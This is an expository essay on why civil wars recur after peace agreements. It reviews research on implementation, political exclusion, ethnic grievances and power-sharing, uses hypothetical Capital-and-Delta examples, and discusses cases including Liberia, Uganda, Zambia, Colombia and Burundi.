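In the best-known test, *Implementing the Peace* (2015), Joshi and Quinn added up how much of each comprehensive agreement signed since 1989 the parties had carried out, and compared this with how long peace lasted. Fuller implementation had a statistically significant association with longer peace, both between the signatories and between the government and armed groups that had not signed. They argue that carrying out an agreement eases the commitment problem, because each step gives former enemies some evidence about what the other side will do next.

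Other studies of the same data have similar results. Joshi and colleagues combined eight provisions on armies, police and disarmament into an index of security reform, and their survival analysis linked reform to less conflict, again including conflict with groups outside the deal. In *Liberal peace implementation and the durability of post-war peace*, Mac Ginty, Lee and Joshi (2019) found that peace lasted longer where governments carried out the liberal parts of their accords. But the Peace Accords Matrix contains only 34 accords, so these studies cover the same small group of countries and should not count as independent confirmations.

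Peace may also partly cause implementation. Local elections and farm surveys are much easier to carry out when there is no fighting. If the Delta is secretly preparing for war, it will stall on disarmament, the Capital will respond by delaying the payments, and the implementation score will fall before the first battle. A statistician would then see poor implementation followed by war, although the decision to fight came first. Using last year's score to predict this year's war reduces this problem, but leaders who expect a war can start stalling two years ahead.

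Colombia appears to fit the finding about groups that did not sign. Armed groups there had about 29,000 members in 2026, according to military figures cited by MercoPress, up from about 13,000 in 2022. Weak implementation may have helped them recruit. But they also compete for coca routes, gold mines and border crossings in areas that the FARC left and the state never occupied, and one country's history is not enough to separate these causes.

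### Where leaders sign inclusive deals

Researchers cannot assign inclusive bargains to countries at random. Leaders choose whether to make them, and whatever influences that choice may also affect the chance of another war.

Suppose 100 countries have had civil wars, and inclusion has no effect on whether war returns. In 60 of them peace is easy to keep, perhaps because foreign patrons have lost interest, and 20 per cent relapse. In the other 40 peace is hard to keep, and 60 per cent relapse. Leaders sign inclusive deals in 45 of the easy countries and 10 of the hard ones. War returns in 15 of these 55 countries, or 27 per cent. Of the 45 countries without inclusive deals, 15 are easy and 30 are hard, and war returns in 21, or 47 per cent. Inclusion appears to prevent war only because leaders signed inclusive deals mostly where peace was easy to keep.

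The bias can also go the other way. A government that can win will often try to, so inclusive deals may be concentrated where neither side can defeat the other and both remain armed. If those conditions make peace harder, the percentages above could be reversed, and inclusive deals would appear to cause wars. But a stalemate could also make peace easier, since leaders who expect to gain nothing from another offensive have less reason to launch one. Researchers can't know in advance which effect is larger, so they can't just adjust the results in one direction.

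Mason describes how the length, deadliness and aims of a war influence how it ends. He also cites a comparison by Hartzell in which wars that ended in military victory had an average of 170,706 battle deaths, against 87,487 for those that ended in negotiated settlements. He infers that negotiation saves lives by ending wars sooner, but leaders may also find it easier to settle wars that were less bloody from the start. Victories were twice as common as settlements during the Cold War, whereas Mason counts 42 negotiated settlements and 23 victories after it. Differences between wars that ended in settlement and those that ended in victory may therefore partly reflect differences between the two periods.

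Statistical controls can account for some of this, such as poverty, the length of the war and the number of dead. They can do little about the factions' relative strength, because no dataset measures it well. If the Capital and the Delta are evenly matched, fear of each other may lead them to sign an inclusive deal and also to keep the peace.

The choice of agreements to study can introduce another bias. UCDP's separate collection of 355 peace agreements from 1975 to 2018 includes agreements whether or not they ended a conflict (Hogbladh 2021, *Peace Agreements in Armed Conflicts*). A collection limited to agreements that stopped the fighting would leave out every inclusive deal that collapsed within weeks.

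### Why a stripped partner counts as a success

Suppose the Capital stops the oil payments in the fourth year after signing and has taken everything else from the Delta by the eighth. If the Delta is too weak to resist and nobody dies in the ten years after signing, every cell of the earlier table reads "success".

Kreutz's coders base the outcome on the last year of fighting and the first quiet year, so later events don't change it. In PA-X the agreement remains as inclusive as when it was signed. The Peace Accords Matrix could record the missing payments, but only if the written accord mentioned them, and only for ten years. UCDP would record the end of the agreement only if a signatory contested it, and a frightened signatory may not. Ethnic Power Relations would be the most likely to show the change, if the Delta were an ethnic group and the coders recognized that any titles its leaders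 still had carried no real power.

A survival model that fixes inclusion at the date of signature would count this case as ten years of evidence that inclusive bargains keep the peace, although inclusion lasted only three years and fear explains much of the peace after that. Updating the measure every year would correct this, but the later peaceful years would then count as evidence that exclusion keeps the peace. A researcher who wants to know how long bargains last has to make the end of the bargain the event in the model and record separately whether the fighting returned.

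Colombia is a more ambiguous case because much of what its former guerrillas and villagers lack was never delivered, rather than taken away. President Abelardo de la Espriella, who took office in August 2026 and regards the accord as a mistake, has cut the budget of the tribunal that tries former guerrillas and soldiers. The Ombudsman counts 521 signatories killed since 2016. These killings would not by themselves count as a return to war between the government and the old FARC under UCDP's definition, which requires armed force between two parties. A researcher who studies only those two parties might therefore call the peace a success, while one who studies the whole country would call it a failure because of the fighting with other groups. At the government's request, the United Nations mission will stop monitoring rural reform, leaving researchers with one fewer source for checking the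 land figures.

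## Exclusion of former rivals and the return to war

In *Why Peace Fails* (2012), Charles Call examined fifteen civil wars that resumed after most people had come to regard the peace as secure. He argued that political exclusion was the main cause of most of these recurrences, and that it mattered far more than poverty, natural resources or weak states, to which many earlier researchers had traced civil wars. Call combined a statistical analysis with a detailed history of Liberia and shorter studies of the other fourteen cases.

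### Call's fifteen cases

Call uses "exclusion" to mean that a government keeps former opponents out of the political process, not that it adopts policies they dislike. Jones and colleagues quote him describing participation as the chance to compete in elections or to have representatives in appointed state offices. Posts in the army and police are especially important because a group wants power mainly for its own safety. Call also thinks that disappointing former fighters who expected a place is especially dangerous for a government. On this view, the Capital runs a greater risk by promising commissions to the Delta's officers and then withdrawing them than by never offering any.

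A party that loses a fair election isn't excluded in this sense, because it could have won. But it becomes excluded if the winner then dismisses every officer from the losing side.

| Main cause of the new war, according to Call | Cases |
|---|---|
| A new act of exclusion, in a separatist conflict | Sudan, Chechnya, South Ossetia, Tibet |
| A new act of exclusion, in another kind of conflict | Liberia, Central African Republic, Haiti, East Timor, Zimbabwe |
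| Long-standing exclusion | Burundi, Rwanda |
| Something else | Lebanon, Mali, Nicaragua, Peru |

Exclusion was the most important cause in 11 of the 15 cases. In the four separatist cases, it mostly meant that a central government went back on a region's autonomy, which is different from dismissing ministers in the capital. Call also attributes six of the recurrences to broken power-sharing arrangements, a category that overlaps with the others.

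Call devotes a chapter to the four cases that don't fit his argument. He attributes Nicaragua's second war mainly to outside forces, and Peru's to a mixture of exclusion, coca and a rebel revival. Lebanon and Mali are harder to reconcile with his argument, because war returned to both after their leaders had agreed to share power.

The count of 11 out of 15 is weak evidence by itself of how dangerous exclusion is, because all fifteen countries went back to war. Call compares them with 27 civil wars that did not recur. If governments had excluded their rivals just as seriously in 20 of those 27, war would have returned in 11 of 31 countries with exclusion and 4 of 11 without it, or about 35 per cent of both groups. If they had done so in only three of the 27, the figures would be 79 per cent and 14 per cent. Call reports that inclusion was closely associated with lasting peace in the actual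 cases, so the second set of figures is probably closer to the truth. But he had to judge which cause mattered most in each war, and others might judge differently. His account of the Central African Republic, for example, covers both exclusion and state weakness.

### Liberia after the 1997 election

According to Kieh, in *Peace agreements and the termination of civil wars*, Liberia's first civil war began on Christmas Eve 1989, when Charles Taylor, a former official in President Samuel Doe's government, attacked from Côte d'Ivoire. Taylor had about 150 men. Eng (2024) writes in *Liberian Civil War 1989–96* that Doe's manipulation of elections and his ethnic cleansing had created grievances that Taylor could use, and that Taylor's movement eventually controlled 80 per cent of the country. Members of the Krahn and the Mandingo, two ethnic groups associated with Doe's government, formed a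 rival force called ULIMO, which later split into a mostly Krahn wing under Roosevelt Johnson and a mostly Mandingo wing under Alhaji Kromah.

West African mediators ended the war by giving faction leaders a share in a transitional government, then held an election in July 1997. Taylor won about three quarters of the vote, and his party took large majorities in both houses of the legislature. *Civil War and State Formation*, a book about his rise, covers this period under the heading "Winning a War by Way of Elections".

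The election ended the other factions' guaranteed places in government. Johnson and Kromah had held power because they commanded fighters, but any office they held now depended on Taylor. He gave Johnson a cabinet seat and put Kromah in charge of a reconciliation commission. Within about a year, both men had lost these posts.

Taylor also took control of the security forces. Under the Abuja peace agreement, the parties were supposed to restructure them before the new government took office, but they had not. Taylor dismissed about 2,500 soldiers, many of them Krahn, and filled the security services with veterans of his own movement. By then his rivals had handed in many of their weapons.

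In September 1998 government forces attacked Johnson's base in Monrovia and killed many Krahn. Johnson escaped to the American embassy and then left the country. Prosecutors charged him and Kromah with treason. Those who had fought Taylor could now see that giving up politics might not keep them safe.

Armed groups began raiding northern Liberia from Guinea in 1999. The next year ULIMO veterans and other exiles formed Liberians United for Reconciliation and Democracy (LURD), which launched a sustained offensive. A second, mostly Krahn group attacked from Côte d'Ivoire in 2003, and Taylor resigned that August.

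The order of events fits Call's argument well. Taylor's opponents lost their offices, then their places in the army, then their physical safety, and war followed. But Sekou Conneh, not Johnson or Kromah, led LURD. Conneh was a businessman who had not commanded a major faction in the first war. Taylor's treatment of the two former commanders probably mattered more for its effect on how thousands of ex-fighters saw their own prospects than for the harm it did to the two men.

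Exclusion also doesn't explain how the exiles acquired an army. Guinea's president regarded Taylor as a threat, partly because Taylor had backed rebels in neighbouring Sierra Leone, and he let LURD operate from Guinean territory. Without that help, the angry exiles in Conakry might never have become an armed force. Poverty and a weak state made Liberia easier to attack, but both were already present when the fighting stopped in 1996, so they cannot explain why it resumed three years later.

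### Why those left out have little to lose

Joshi and Mason (2011), in *Civil War Settlements, Size of Governing Coalition, and Durability of Peace*, made a more general version of this argument. Earlier researchers had linked lasting peace to how a war ended and to the terms of power-sharing. Joshi and Mason argued that both matter because they determine who joins the governing coalition. Coalition members have more to lose from a return to war than outsiders, who have little to lose, so a settlement that enlarges the coalition should make peace last longer.

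The test covered periods of peace after civil wars between 1946 and 2005. It included countries where peace held, which avoids the main problem with studying only the wars that recurred.

Suppose the Capital and the Delta share the $1 billion of annual oil income and leave out the mountain faction, which has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war. War would permanently destroy a fifth of the income, so fighting is worth $80 million a year to the mountain faction on average. Raising and feeding an army costs it the equivalent of $50 million a year. It gets nothing in peacetime, so it gains $30 million a year by rebelling. If it already received $35 million a year from the oil, it would do better not to rebel.

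The other two factions, the Capital and the Delta, would also do better to pay. A war would cut their expected joint income from $1 billion a year to $720 million, whereas buying off the mountain faction would cost them $35 million. They may exclude it anyway because they underestimate it, or because they fear that it will spend the $35 million on weapons and then demand more.

The size of a coalition is also an imperfect guide to the risk of renewed war, because a president can add six small parties to his cabinet and still exclude the one rival who has an army.

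### Excluded ethnic groups

Other researchers have studied the effects of exclusion on first civil wars as well as repeated ones. In *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War*, Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug (2013) argued that scholars had dismissed grievances because they measured them badly. Earlier studies often measured inequality between individuals, which can show that a country has many poor people and a few rich ones, but not that all its ministers and generals come from the same ethnic group. Cederman and his co-authors instead measured the political and economic exclusion of each group, and found that both had a strong effect on the risk of civil war.

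Exclusion is thought to lead to war in several steps. Members of an excluded group compare their position with that of other groups, decide that it is unjust and blame the state. Leaders organise them to demand change, and war becomes likely if the government refuses or responds with force. Groups that have recently lost power are the most likely to rebel, especially if they used to dominate. This suggests that removing a former partner from power is riskier than never having included it, at least while it can still fight.

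Their main result is similar whether they define wars as all conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in a year or only those that eventually killed at least 1,000 people. It also holds if they count only first wars.

Even if exclusion greatly raises a group's risk of civil war, most excluded groups stay at peace, because civil wars are rare. Suppose a group with a share of power has a 0.5 per cent chance of entering a civil war in any year, and exclusion triples this to 1.5 per cent. Over ten years, the chance would be about 14 per cent for an excluded group and 5 per cent for one that shares power. These figures are invented, but in the real data too, exclusion is a poor basis for predicting that a particular group will rebel.

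Statistics of this kind also can't show whether the steps occurred in the expected order. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) tries to check them in fifteen major civil wars that began between 1991 and 2021. The researchers selected every case in which a rebel group represented an excluded ethnic group that had not been involved in an earlier civil war. They looked for organised demands before the war that referred to the group's exclusion, and for a government that failed to meet them consistently.

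They found both in nine of the fifteen cases. In six of the nine, the government made no concessions and attacked the group indiscriminately. Nepal's police, for instance, launched Operation Romeo in 1995 to eliminate left-wing radicals in districts where many Indigenous people lived. They arrested people at random, and tortured, raped and killed some of them, which drove others to join the Maoists. The other five were the wars of the Albanians in Kosovo, the Armenians in Azerbaijan, the Fur in Sudan, the Banyamulenge in Zaire and the Murle in South Sudan.

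In the other three cases, governments alternated between concessions and force. Georgia rejected Abkhazia's declaration of independence in 1990, but then agreed to let the Abkhaz, who made up less than a fifth of the region's population, control a majority of seats in the regional parliament. The deal collapsed as Georgian politicians fought among themselves, and Georgian troops invaded in 1992. The Chechen and Bosnian Serb wars followed a similar pattern. Partial concessions helped each group organise, and force convinced its members that they couldn't rely on what they had gained.

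Nine of the fifteen cases support the theory, which is respectable for a subject as complicated as civil war. But the researchers did not study excluded groups that stayed peaceful, so they cannot say how often repression or half-hearted concessions lead to war. Outside involvement also complicates some of the nine cases. For example, several accounts say that Rwanda's government orchestrated the Banyamulenge rebellion.

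### When war comes before exclusion

In the other six cases, fighting led to the exclusion. Three of them were in Afghanistan. Tajik and Uzbek forces, for example, held Kabul until the Taliban captured it in 1996. The Tajik and Uzbek forces then retreated north and continued fighting, and researchers began to count them as excluded rebels instead of members of the government.

In Congo-Brazzaville, the Lari and Bakongo had a place in President Pascal Lissouba's government when fighting broke out in the capital in 1997. They lost it that October, when the militias of former president Denis Sassou-Nguesso took the city with Angolan support. Most of those who fought for the Lari and Bakongo in 1998 had been fighting before this defeat. Rwanda's Hutu army also lost power by losing a war, in 1994, and crossed into Zaire with its officers and heavy weapons. It began raiding Rwanda three months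 after the genocide ended.

A researcher who saw only the dates of exclusion and of the next major outbreak would count these cases as evidence that exclusion causes war. This is a particular problem for studies of recurrence, because the loser of the last war is often both excluded and still armed. When the 2025 researchers repeated the analysis by Cederman and colleagues without the doubtful cases, exclusion was still associated with war, but somewhat less strongly.

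The sixth case, Iraq, is harder to classify. The Sunni insurgency began by the middle of 2003, but the main Sunni party did not leave the government until late 2004. The researchers therefore treat the exclusion as a result of the war, although they accept that fear of future Shia domination was one motive for the insurgents. They had a good reason for not counting such fears, since any ruling group that fights to keep its position could claim to be afraid of losing it. But the commitment problem is about this kind of fear, and if the Sunni insurgents were acting on it, they went to war partly because they expected to be excluded, before any exclusion took place.

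Governments may exclude groups that they already expect to rebel. Philip Roessler found in 2011 that African rulers were more likely to exclude ethnic groups that posed a credible threat. They preferred to risk a rebellion in the provinces rather than a coup. If so, excluded groups would have been more dangerous than others even with a share of power, and the usual statistics exaggerate the effect of exclusion. Taylor may have purged Krahn soldiers partly because he expected them to rebel, since he had good reason to doubt their loyalty.

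Rulers may also do the opposite, bringing dangerous groups into government and excluding those that could never rebel, which would make exclusion look safer than it is.

In 2016 Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman tried to avoid this problem by using colonial history. British and French rule had left different patterns of exclusion at independence, which could not have resulted from what later governments expected. They again found that exclusion increased conflict. Their method works only if the coloniser's identity affected later wars solely through exclusion. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* disputes that assumption because the British also strengthened local ethnic leaders, who can sometimes settle disputes before they become rebellions.

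### Zambia and Uganda

Comparing whole countries over several decades makes it easier to see who excluded whom and when. Lindemann (2008), in *Do inclusive elite bargains matter?*, asked why 24 African countries had experienced civil war by 2007 while 22 others had not. He counted five civil wars in Uganda and none in Zambia. Both are poor, landlocked and ethnically diverse, and both were British protectorates until the early 1960s.

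Lindemann argued that some ruling parties gave leaders from all the important groups access to state jobs and rents, while others kept both for a narrow circle. Excluded leaders had a reason to organise a rebellion, and they had followers who shared their resentment.

Kenneth Kaunda, Zambia's first president, divided senior posts among the country's main regions and language groups, and moved ministers between posts often enough that none could easily build his own base of support. In Uganda, Milton Obote sent the army against the king of Buganda, the country's largest kingdom, in 1966, and relied heavily on soldiers from the north, his home region. Idi Amin overthrew him in 1971 and had many Acholi and Langi soldiers killed. When Yoweri Museveni's rebels captured Kampala in 1986, northern soldiers from the defeated army fled, and some were fighting him within months. Successive Ugandan rulers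 left trained soldiers without careers and afraid for their lives.

Uganda's history supports Lindemann's argument, but it also shows the same feedback between war and exclusion as Afghanistan and Congo. Museveni's opponents lost their places in the army because he had just beaten them in a war. Zambia never had a civil war, so it is better evidence of how a government might prevent a first war than of how it might reconcile enemies afterwards.

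Poverty doesn't explain the difference between the two countries. Lindemann accepts the finding, which holds across many datasets, that poor countries are more likely to have civil wars. But Zambia, Malawi, Tanzania, Niger and Burkina Faso were among Africa's poorest economic performers and had avoided civil war by his count. Low-level violence can also scare off investors before a war officially begins, so some of the poverty may be a result of conflict. Ethnic diversity doesn't explain the difference either, and two of the studies he reviews found less civil war in the more diverse African countries.

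His 2008 paper proposed this argument as a framework for research and did not test it across all 46 countries. Burkina Faso and Cameroon, which he listed as countries without civil war, have faced serious insurgencies since the mid-2010s. The argument also becomes circular if the main evidence that a bargain had to include a leader is that he rebelled.

Inclusion did not make Zambia prosperous either. In the title of a later paper, Lindemann called its condition an "unproductive peace".

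### Weak states and governments without constraints

State weakness is a more serious rival explanation than poverty. In a 2010 background paper for the World Bank, Fearon found that weak financial, administrative and coercive capacity predicted civil war better than political grievances or ethnic inclusion did. Jones and colleagues advise treating this result as provisional because the data are poor. They also report that the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, could account for more than 80 per cent of state failures with four variables: state discrimination, regime type, infant mortality and conflict in neighbouring countries. Exclusion was therefore only part of the explanation.

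State weakness and exclusion can also combine to cause war. Seven of the nine wars since 1991 that fit the grievance theory involved governments with relatively little coercive capacity. Nepal's police had no training in fighting insurgents and little information about who the Maoists were, so they punished whole districts. A stronger state might have excluded the same people but avoided war by arresting a few dozen organisers. If this is right, some of the peace in strong states depends on successful repression, and the excluded groups there may be no more content than those who rebelled elsewhere.

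Walter argued in *Why Bad Governance Leads to Repeat Civil War* (2015) that war is most likely to return where political and legal institutions place few constraints on the government. Rebels there can't rely on the government's promises and can hold it to account only by fighting.

Her finding is compatible with Call's, because an unrestrained president is free to exclude his rivals. Taylor could dismiss and prosecute his opponents partly because his party controlled the legislature and the courts were weak. The two explanations are therefore difficult to compare statistically. If weak constraints cause war by allowing exclusion, constraints will appear to make little difference once a researcher adjusts for exclusion, even though they were the original problem.

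The two explanations lead to different advice. Call's argument suggests giving former rivals a place in government. By Walter's argument, a faction might accept having no ministers if it could trust the courts to protect its leaders and let them compete in the next election. Liberia's factions went into the 1997 vote without that protection, so losing was much more dangerous for them than for an ordinary opposition party.

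## Sharing offices, armies, territory and revenue

Liberia's peace deal gave faction leaders posts in a transitional government, but the posts lapsed when Charles Taylor won the election. Negotiators can offer a weaker faction other protections, some of which are harder to remove. In *Institutionalizing Peace*, Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) distinguished four kinds of power-sharing, in which former enemies share or divide political, military, territorial or economic power. The table applies these four kinds to the Delta.

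| Kind | Typical terms | What it protects the Delta against | How the Capital could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Cabinet posts, reserved seats, a veto | Laws and prosecutions in which it has no say | Leave its ministers without staff or budgets |
| Military | Places for its officers and fighters in the national army | An attack after it has disarmed | Post its officers to remote garrisons, or retire them |
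| Territorial | Self-government for its region | Losing everything when it loses office in the capital | Split the region in two and appoint both governors |
| Economic | A fixed share of oil income, land or public jobs | Being unable to pay its followers | Delay the payments, or understate the income |

The protections often depend on one another. The Delta's oil money passes through the central bank, so the Delta needs an official there who can see the accounts and is safe from arrest. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), reviewing research on authoritarian governments, argue that a ruler who hands out money or titles shares power only if the deal also makes breaking it harmful to him. By that test, a general with two loyal brigades near the presidential palace has a share in power, while a minister without a budget doesn't.

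### Counting promises

Hartzell and Hoddie examined the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. Using survival analysis, they found that the more kinds of power-sharing an agreement contained, the more likely peace was to last. They thought that combining several kinds made former enemies feel secure enough to keep the peace without outside enforcement.

Their method counts what the parties promised, whether or not anybody carried it out. Mehler (2009), in *Peace and power sharing*, also asked how they could conclude that power-sharing made combatants feel secure without asking any of them. Leaders who already intend to keep the peace may be more willing to negotiate all four subjects.

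Researchers disagree about how many cases of power-sharing have followed civil wars. *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building* (Sambanis 2020) compares several counts. Fearon and Laitin found only nine cases since 1945, while Hartzell and Hoddie found more than 30 in roughly the same period. Fearon and Laitin's count is lower because they asked whether the rebels got what they had fought for, instead of whether anyone signed a settlement.

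### Carrying the promises out

In *From Words to Deeds*, Jarstad and Nilsson (2008) studied 83 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004, 70 of which provided for power-sharing. Most of these 70 contained only one kind: 17 had a political pact on central government, 9 a military pact on merging forces and 20 a territorial pact on decentralisation. For each pact, they recorded whether the parties had carried it out in full within five years of signing. They did not test economic power-sharing.

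Peace between the signatories was more likely to last once they had carried out a military or territorial pact. Political pacts were also associated with longer peace, but the association was not statistically significant, and the sample is probably too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

The hazard ratios for the other two pacts, military and territorial, are a few quintillionths, which taken literally would mean that these countries had practically no risk of renewed war. Survival models produce such figures when a group contains no failures, so peace seems to have held in every case where the parties fully carried out one of these pacts. But there were few such cases, and one or two collapses would have made the results much less extreme.

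An older study by Hoddie and Hartzell, *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (2003), had a similar result. It examined the 16 agreements between 1980 and 1996 that shared or divided military power, and found better prospects for peace where the parties had fully carried out those terms. Jarstad and Nilsson used a narrower definition of a military pact, which leaves out deals that merely let each side keep its own army. That definition would exclude the Delta's 8,000 fighters under their own commander, even though they may protect the Delta better than a merged army would.

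Merging armies also carries risks. Bell, Gluckstein and colleagues (2018), who studied the military terms of agreements in the PA-X collection, warn that armies often expand when they should shrink. Central control over them can also weaken, which is dangerous if the peace process breaks down.

### Why a costly concession is more convincing

Jarstad and Nilsson explain their results by costly signalling. The other side can learn something about a leader's intentions from a concession if making it would hurt a dishonest leader more than an honest one.

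Suppose the Capital is secretly planning to attack the Delta and take all the oil. Success would be worth $4 billion to it, and failure would cost it $2 billion. While its own officers hold every important command, it has a 70 per cent chance of success, so an attack is worth $2.2 billion on average. If it puts Delta officers in charge of half the brigades around the capital, its chance falls to 30 per cent and an attack would lose it $200 million on average. Merging the armies therefore costs the Capital a $2.2 billion opportunity if it is planning to attack, but only the expense of the merger, perhaps $100 million, if it is not.

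Giving the Delta a ministry costs either type of Capital a few million dollars, so the Delta learns little from it about which type it faces. The Delta learns much more from the brigades.

But even if Capital is sincere now, it can change its mind when its drones arrive. A signal of its intentions this year therefore doesn't solve the commitment problem. The merged army may still help once the drones arrive, because Delta officers can obstruct an attack. Jarstad and Nilsson's results fit this simpler explanation equally well.

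### Including rivals and restraining rulers

A different classification produced a much less favourable result for cabinet seats. *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* (Gates, Graham and colleagues, 2016) separates three types of rule. Inclusive rules reserve places in central government for several groups. Dispersive rules move authority to regions or other bodies. Constraining rules limit what any government may do, for instance through civil liberties protected by independent courts. In a global dataset of first and repeated civil wars, only constraining rules reduced the risk of war.

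Their explanation is that a cabinet seat protects the Delta's leader but does little for a farmer whom the police beat at a checkpoint, and rebel commanders need to recruit such farmers. Courts that punish the police for such beatings make recruitment harder. This agrees with Walter's finding that civil war tends to return where institutions place few limits on a government.

It is less useful as advice to negotiators. Strøm, Gates and colleagues found in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint* (2017) that constraining institutions are fairly rare in countries with current or recent civil wars, while inclusive ones are common. A government that accepts independent courts so soon after a war may also be unusually reluctant to repress anyone. Judges need years to show that they will rule against a president, while a reserved ministry can start work within a week.

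Several members of the same team later gave a more favourable account of inclusion. *Power Sharing* (Bormann, Cederman and colleagues, 2019) compared formal rules with what governments did, and found that inclusive and territorial rules affected ethnic conflict mostly by leading rulers to share power in practice. A dataset that credits a country with rules it no longer follows will tend to miss this effect. Sambanis found such a case in related data by Graham, Miller and Strøm, which list Cyprus among the best examples of inclusive power-sharing for 1975 to 2010. The island's 1960 constitution reserves offices for Turkish Cypriots, but the government in Nicosia has not represented them since the partition of 1974.

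### Armed rivals inside the government

Bringing a rival into government also puts him close to the president, where he can more easily stage a coup. Roessler argues in *The Enemy Within* (2011) that African rulers often exclude rivals for this reason, accepting a higher risk of civil war to reduce the risk of a coup. A colonel in the palace guard may need only a few hundred men and one night to seize power, while rebels have to fight their way in from the provinces.

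The danger can grow even if neither side is plotting. The Delta's officers place friends in the guard in case the president turns on them. This looks to the president like preparation for a coup, so he promotes his cousins, which gives the officers more reason to act first. Rival bodyguards fought in South Sudan's capital in 2016, less than a year after the first of the country's two power-sharing deals.

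Roessler combined the Ethnic Power Relations data with his own records of who took part in African coups and rebellions. Rulers were especially likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power. In the three years after such a purge, those allies and their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they held top positions in the regime.

A president may accept a higher risk of civil war because he cares more about keeping his job than about avoiding war. Suppose the Delta would rebel in 10 per cent of years if excluded and 1 per cent if included. If a fifth of rebellions overthrow the president, exclusion gives him a 2 per cent chance of losing power each year. If the Delta's officers, once included, would attempt a coup in 5 per cent of years and succeed half the time, inclusion gives him a 2.7 per cent chance from coups and rebellions combined. He therefore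 excludes the Delta, although this makes civil war ten times more likely.

Roessler and Ohls argue in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States* that a president will share power with a rival rather than exclude it if each side is strong enough to retake the state when shut out. The rival's strength makes exclusion dangerous for the president. The president's own support in the country deters the rival from using its share of power to seize all of it, since a coup would only start another war.

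The next table extends the example. A strong Delta captures the capital in 60 per cent of its rebellions, and its officers attempt a coup in 15 per cent of years if the president's supporters could not fight back afterwards. All the figures are invented.

| Strength of the Delta | Strength of the president's supporters | His yearly risk if he excludes the Delta | His yearly risk if he includes it | His choice |
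|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 2.0% | 7.7% | Exclude |
| Weak | Strong | 2.0% | 2.7% | Exclude |
| Strong | Weak | 6.0% | 8.1% | Exclude |
| Strong | Strong | 6.0% | 3.1% | Share |

Even in the bottom row, most of the president's remaining risk comes from a coup. Roessler's book *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa* also reports that where both sides are strong, there is more power-sharing and less rebellion, but a higher risk of coups.

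Paine reports that Roessler and Ohls treated a group as strong if it was large and lived close to the capital. Geography predates any particular bargain, so they could not simply infer a group's strength from its having a share. But their measure misses changes in weapons, money and foreign support. If the Delta's fighters go home and its foreign supplier loses interest, the Delta moves from the bottom row to the second, and the president now gains by removing it.

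Wucherpfennig argues in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* that simple estimates understate how well power sharing works, because governments share power mainly where the threat of war is already high. *Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict*, which covers 137 states from 1946 to 2013, argues that leaders build larger coalitions when they are less certain about the threats they face. In its model, satisfying the leaders of violent subgroups lowers the risk of rebellion, but the risk of a coup remains.

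### Burundi

Burundi's settlement was meant to protect both Hutu and Tutsi. Tutsi, about a seventh of the population, had dominated the army since the 1960s. In October 1993 soldiers murdered Melchior Ndadaye, the country's first elected Hutu president, three months after he took office. The civil war that followed killed around 300,000 people. Hutu politicians feared the army's officers, while many Tutsi feared being massacred and losing every election.

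Nelson Mandela mediated Burundi's Arusha agreement of August 2000. Together with the 2005 constitution, it limited Hutu to 60 per cent of the cabinet, gave them 60 per cent and Tutsi 40 per cent of the National Assembly, and divided the Senate equally between them. Most laws needed a two-thirds majority in the Assembly, so Tutsi members could block a bill if they voted together. Neither group could hold more than half the places in the army. The stated purpose of this last limit was to prevent genocide and coups.

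The largest Hutu rebel movement in Burundi, the CNDD-FDD, had not signed the Arusha agreement. It joined the settlement through a separate deal in 2003, which gave it 40 per cent of the officers' posts in a merged army where former enemies served in the same units. It won the elections in 2005 and has governed ever since. For some years Burundi had competing parties and a lively press, and did not return to full civil war.

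In April 2015 President Pierre Nkurunziza announced that he would seek a third term, claiming that his first did not count because parliament had elected him. His opponents said he was breaking the Arusha agreement. Police shot demonstrators, and the ruling party's youth league was especially brutal, according to *Bye-bye Arusha Accords as Burundi solidifies one-party rule*, a 2025 opinion article in the Mail & Guardian.

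In May, General Godefroid Niyombare led a coup attempt. He was a Hutu who had fought for the CNDD-FDD, and Nkurunziza had dismissed him as intelligence chief three months earlier. Arusha's negotiators had designed the army quota to stop Tutsi officers from overthrowing a Hutu government, but this attempt came from the president's former comrade, as Roessler's argument would suggest. Loyal troops defeated it within two days. Human-rights groups later reported that the security forces had killed, arrested or driven out many officers of the old, mostly Tutsi army.

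Burundi's 2018 constitution kept the main ethnic quotas but required the Senate to review them within five years. It also ended the two-thirds requirement for ordinary laws, so Tutsi members kept their seats but could no longer block most bills.

Burundi's ruling party, the CNDD-FDD, won all 100 contested seats in the Assembly in 2025. This did not break the ethnic quotas, because every party has to put both Hutu and Tutsi on its list, and the ruling party fills the Tutsi places with its own Tutsi members. The quotas guarantee ethnic representation but do not protect rival factions.

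Agathon Rwasa, who led another Hutu rebel movement in the war, became the government's main challenger. The authorities suspended his party in 2023, then reinstated it with Rwasa sidelined. In late November 2026 the electoral commission rejected his candidacy for the May 2027 presidential election (Africanews, *Burundi bars main opposition leader from next year's presidential election*, 2026). The commission said he had registered as an independent while still belonging to a party. He had two days to appeal to the Constitutional Court. Candidates must also pay a deposit of 100 million francs, about $33,000, which opposition parties say is meant to keep them out.

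The armies that fought Burundi's civil war have not resumed fighting each other, but in October the UN Human Rights Council expressed concern about a rise in extrajudicial killings and disappearances. Africanews' *Burundi marks 33 years since Ndadaye's assassination amid concerns over democracy* (2026) quotes the president of UPRONA, historically the main Tutsi-led party, as saying that Burundi had achieved peace and warning of a return to one-party rule.

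### Do quotas preserve the divisions of the war?

Critics say ethnic quotas reward politicians for maintaining wartime identities. A politician who holds office as a Tutsi has little reason to seek Hutu votes, and a party that appeals to everyone may find the best posts already assigned. Cammett and Malesky (2012), in *Power Sharing in Postconflict Societies*, add that shared cabinets, vetoes and civil service quotas can paralyse a government, because each group uses its ministries to block the others.

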